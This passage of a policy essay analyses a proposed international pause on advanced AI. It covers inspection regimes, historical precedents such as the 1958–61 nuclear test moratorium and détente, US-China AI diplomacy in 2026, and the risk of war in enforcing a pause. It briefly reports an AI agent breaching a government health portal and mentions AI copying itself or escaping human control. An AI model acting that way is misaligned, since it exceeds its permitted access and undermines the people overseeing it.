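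A secret government project would be harder to expose than a secret company. Armed forces would not want foreign inspectors in their data centres, and the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which is where a government would probably hide forbidden work. Whistle-blowers might not help either. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it but learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspections, so its failure is weak evidence against a pause with inspections. But the programme shows that thousands of people can keep a secret for years when their government punishes anyone who talks.

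### Who decides when the pause ends?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, called FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence counterproductive and silly. He asked how a government would put it into practice. Somebody would have to decide whether scientists agreed, and it's unclear how scientists could learn that superintelligence is safe if nobody may build it. An official body allowed to build it might gain enormous power.

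MIRI's draft answers only part of this. Its technical body would have experts, but it could relax the rules only if the American and Chinese governments both agreed. Either government could refuse indefinitely if it valued the protection of the pause more than advanced AI. The internationally monitored project that might follow the pause would also closely resemble the powerful body that Ball fears.

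Some advocates of a ban don't want it to be permanent. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* argues that holding AI at its present level forever would probably require draconian control over what people think and do. The piece is from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The concession is sensible, but it leaves open how a future government would recognise the right moment to end the ban.

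Another option is to choose the dates of a pause in advance. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. They would train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

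A fixed end date avoids arguments over who decides when the pause ends, but safety researchers may not have finished their work by then. The pause would also become harder to police over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power would keep growing, so a secret project could match the most advanced pre-pause systems more quickly. Inspections fast enough to detect such a project in 2035 might therefore be too slow in 2039.

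### Suspensions of rivalry that governments have tried

A truce between rival powers is harder to police than an AI pause because rivalry has no physical input to monitor, as AI has chips. If one power funds a political party in a country allied with its rival, people may disagree about whether it is competing, helping a friend or breaking the truce. Three past attempts show how much this ambiguity matters.

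The closest precedent for a pause in an arms race is the nuclear-test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors in each other's territory, but a nuclear explosion was a clear event, and atmospheric tests left fallout that other countries could detect. Small underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. It was also not entirely clear what counted as a test, and American scientists secretly carried out experiments with tiny nuclear yields.

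The moratorium lasted almost three years. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it did not yet do so. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Relations worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that May, and again during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The Soviet Union openly resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

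Soviet scientists then carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. They had evidently prepared while the moratorium was still in force. Better inspections might have exposed some of the preparations, but would not have stopped a government that had decided to test openly. Two years later the three governments signed the Partial Test-Ban Treaty, which banned the kinds of tests they could already detect. It left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

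The UN's call for a global ceasefire is a closer precedent for a general truce. On 23 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Secretary-General António Guterres asked everyone at war to stop fighting. Most governments endorsed the idea. Armed groups in several countries, including Colombia's National Liberation Army and the communist rebels in the Philippines, announced pauses, but those two groups let theirs lapse within weeks. The Security Council took until July to support the call, partly because the United States and China disagreed about mentioning the World Health Organization. Azerbaijan and Armenia went to war that September.

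Guterres had no monitors and no way to penalize violations. More importantly, the pandemic didn't change what the combatants were fighting over. An army that expected to win still had a reason to continue, and a losing one feared that its enemy would use the ceasefire to rearm.

Détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s, had more success. In 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and limited missile defences. Each side could use satellites to count the other's launchers and see its large radars, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. The limit on missile defences lasted 30 years. But the freeze didn't cover warheads, so both countries put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing.

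At the same summit, they promised not to seek "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense. They never agreed on what this meant. Each supported its own side in Angola and then accused the other of violating the spirit of détente. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the US Senate did not ratify the next arms treaty. Both countries still mostly kept to its numerical limits until 1986, although the friendly relations that had produced them were over.

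### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Current talks on AI are much more modest than any of these agreements. Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

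The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that it also didn't specify which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Australia has already described a similar case, saying that one of OpenAI's agents had breached a government health portal.

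It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had said in a speech that work on the dialogue had begun. He also said the two countries expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet's report mentions no session or results.

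China calls its AI talks with the United States an "important pathway" for global governance and wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In September 2025, however, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

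The month before, the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first session set for Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue lets smaller countries take part, but it can't bind anyone and covers only non-military AI, so it leaves out the military competition that a truce would most need to address.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, such as control nuclear weapons or copy itself without permission, and on ways to enforce the rules. The American and Chinese announcements of September and November 2026 contained no such prohibitions. Some red lines would be easy to accept, since Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear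 launches. Checking compliance would be harder, because inspectors who can count the chips in a building can't easily tell whether a general's software recommends a nuclear strike.

### Which should come first?

The Cold War suggests that a pause doesn't require friendly relations, which weakens the case for tackling rivalry first. The test moratorium began in November 1958, the same month that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that Western troops leave Berlin. The Partial Test-Ban Treaty came less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Governments can restrain one weapon while they compete over almost everything else, provided each fears the weapon and can see what the other is doing. But bad relations make such restraint fragile, as the Berlin crisis of 1961 showed.

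Talks on AI could in turn improve relations, but probably not by much. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. He also thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the current relationship allows. Détente supports both points. The hotline between Washington and Moscow and a 1972 agreement on avoiding naval incidents survived the collapse of détente, but they didn't end the rivalry.

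An opinion article in TIME observed that many people find a global pause politically unpalatable because AGI might be a long way off. It favoured a conditional treaty that governments could sign now, but that would stop development only when AI came close to escaping human control. Governments would have to do less at first, but they would still need to agree on the warning signs and have inspectors ready when those signs appeared.

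Governments might do well to count chips before limiting their use. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that they need largely the same monitoring to slow AI down as to halt it, so the work would be useful under both Amodei's managed pace and a ban. Neither country would have to stop anything while inspectors learned the job. MIRI also proposes starting with transparency and adding restrictions later. Waiting is risky because chips will spread to more owners and China will make more of its own, so a count that is feasible in 2027 may not be in 2035.

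A register of data centres would also give rivals a list of targets. That might make Beijing reluctant to agree to one, though the largest sites are probably already known from satellite images.

### Could enforcing a pause start a war?

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, acknowledges that some governments might be reckless enough to proceed and says that a treaty would need real enforcement. The United States and China could together cut off a small country's chip supply and impose sanctions on it, but they would have few safe options against each other.

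If one of the rival states expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it would exceed the treaty's limit in about three hours and finish the illustrative frontier run in 41 days. Sanctions would hardly have begun to work by then. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and first tested a bomb in October 2006, and diplomats failed to stop it even with nearly four years to do so.

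If one power broke the agreement, the other would have to accept the breach, resume its own training or try to destroy the training site. MIRI's draft makes a violent response easier to justify because it presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption would discourage excuses, but it could also make an accidental breach look like a threat to everyone's survival. The draft includes a dispute process to prevent unnecessary action, though 41 days leaves little time for it. Rivals might also sabotage each other without any treaty, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

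Resuming training is the least dangerous response to a breach of the pause. The United States responded similarly in 1961, when it resumed nuclear testing after the Soviet Union did. The threat of resuming may also be enough to deter cheating. If the race is a stag hunt, each country prefers a joint pause to a race, so a return to racing would be a penalty. The threat works only if the country that kept to the pause discovers the breach early enough to catch up.

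Suppose a treaty would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent, but would have a 10 per cent chance of leading to a showdown, and a fifth of showdowns would end in nuclear war. The treaty would then reduce AI risk by 5 percentage points and add 2 points of nuclear risk. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, this is worthwhile, but it would not be if the treaty reduced AI risk by only 1 point. A race without a treaty might also lead to a preventive attack, so only the risk of war beyond that should count against the treaty.

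The risk also depends on how many chips the treaty leaves in place. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI systems. A government that worries mainly about war might reasonably prefer to destroy them, because ten years' warning would give it time to negotiate, while with only 41 days it might think it had to strike.
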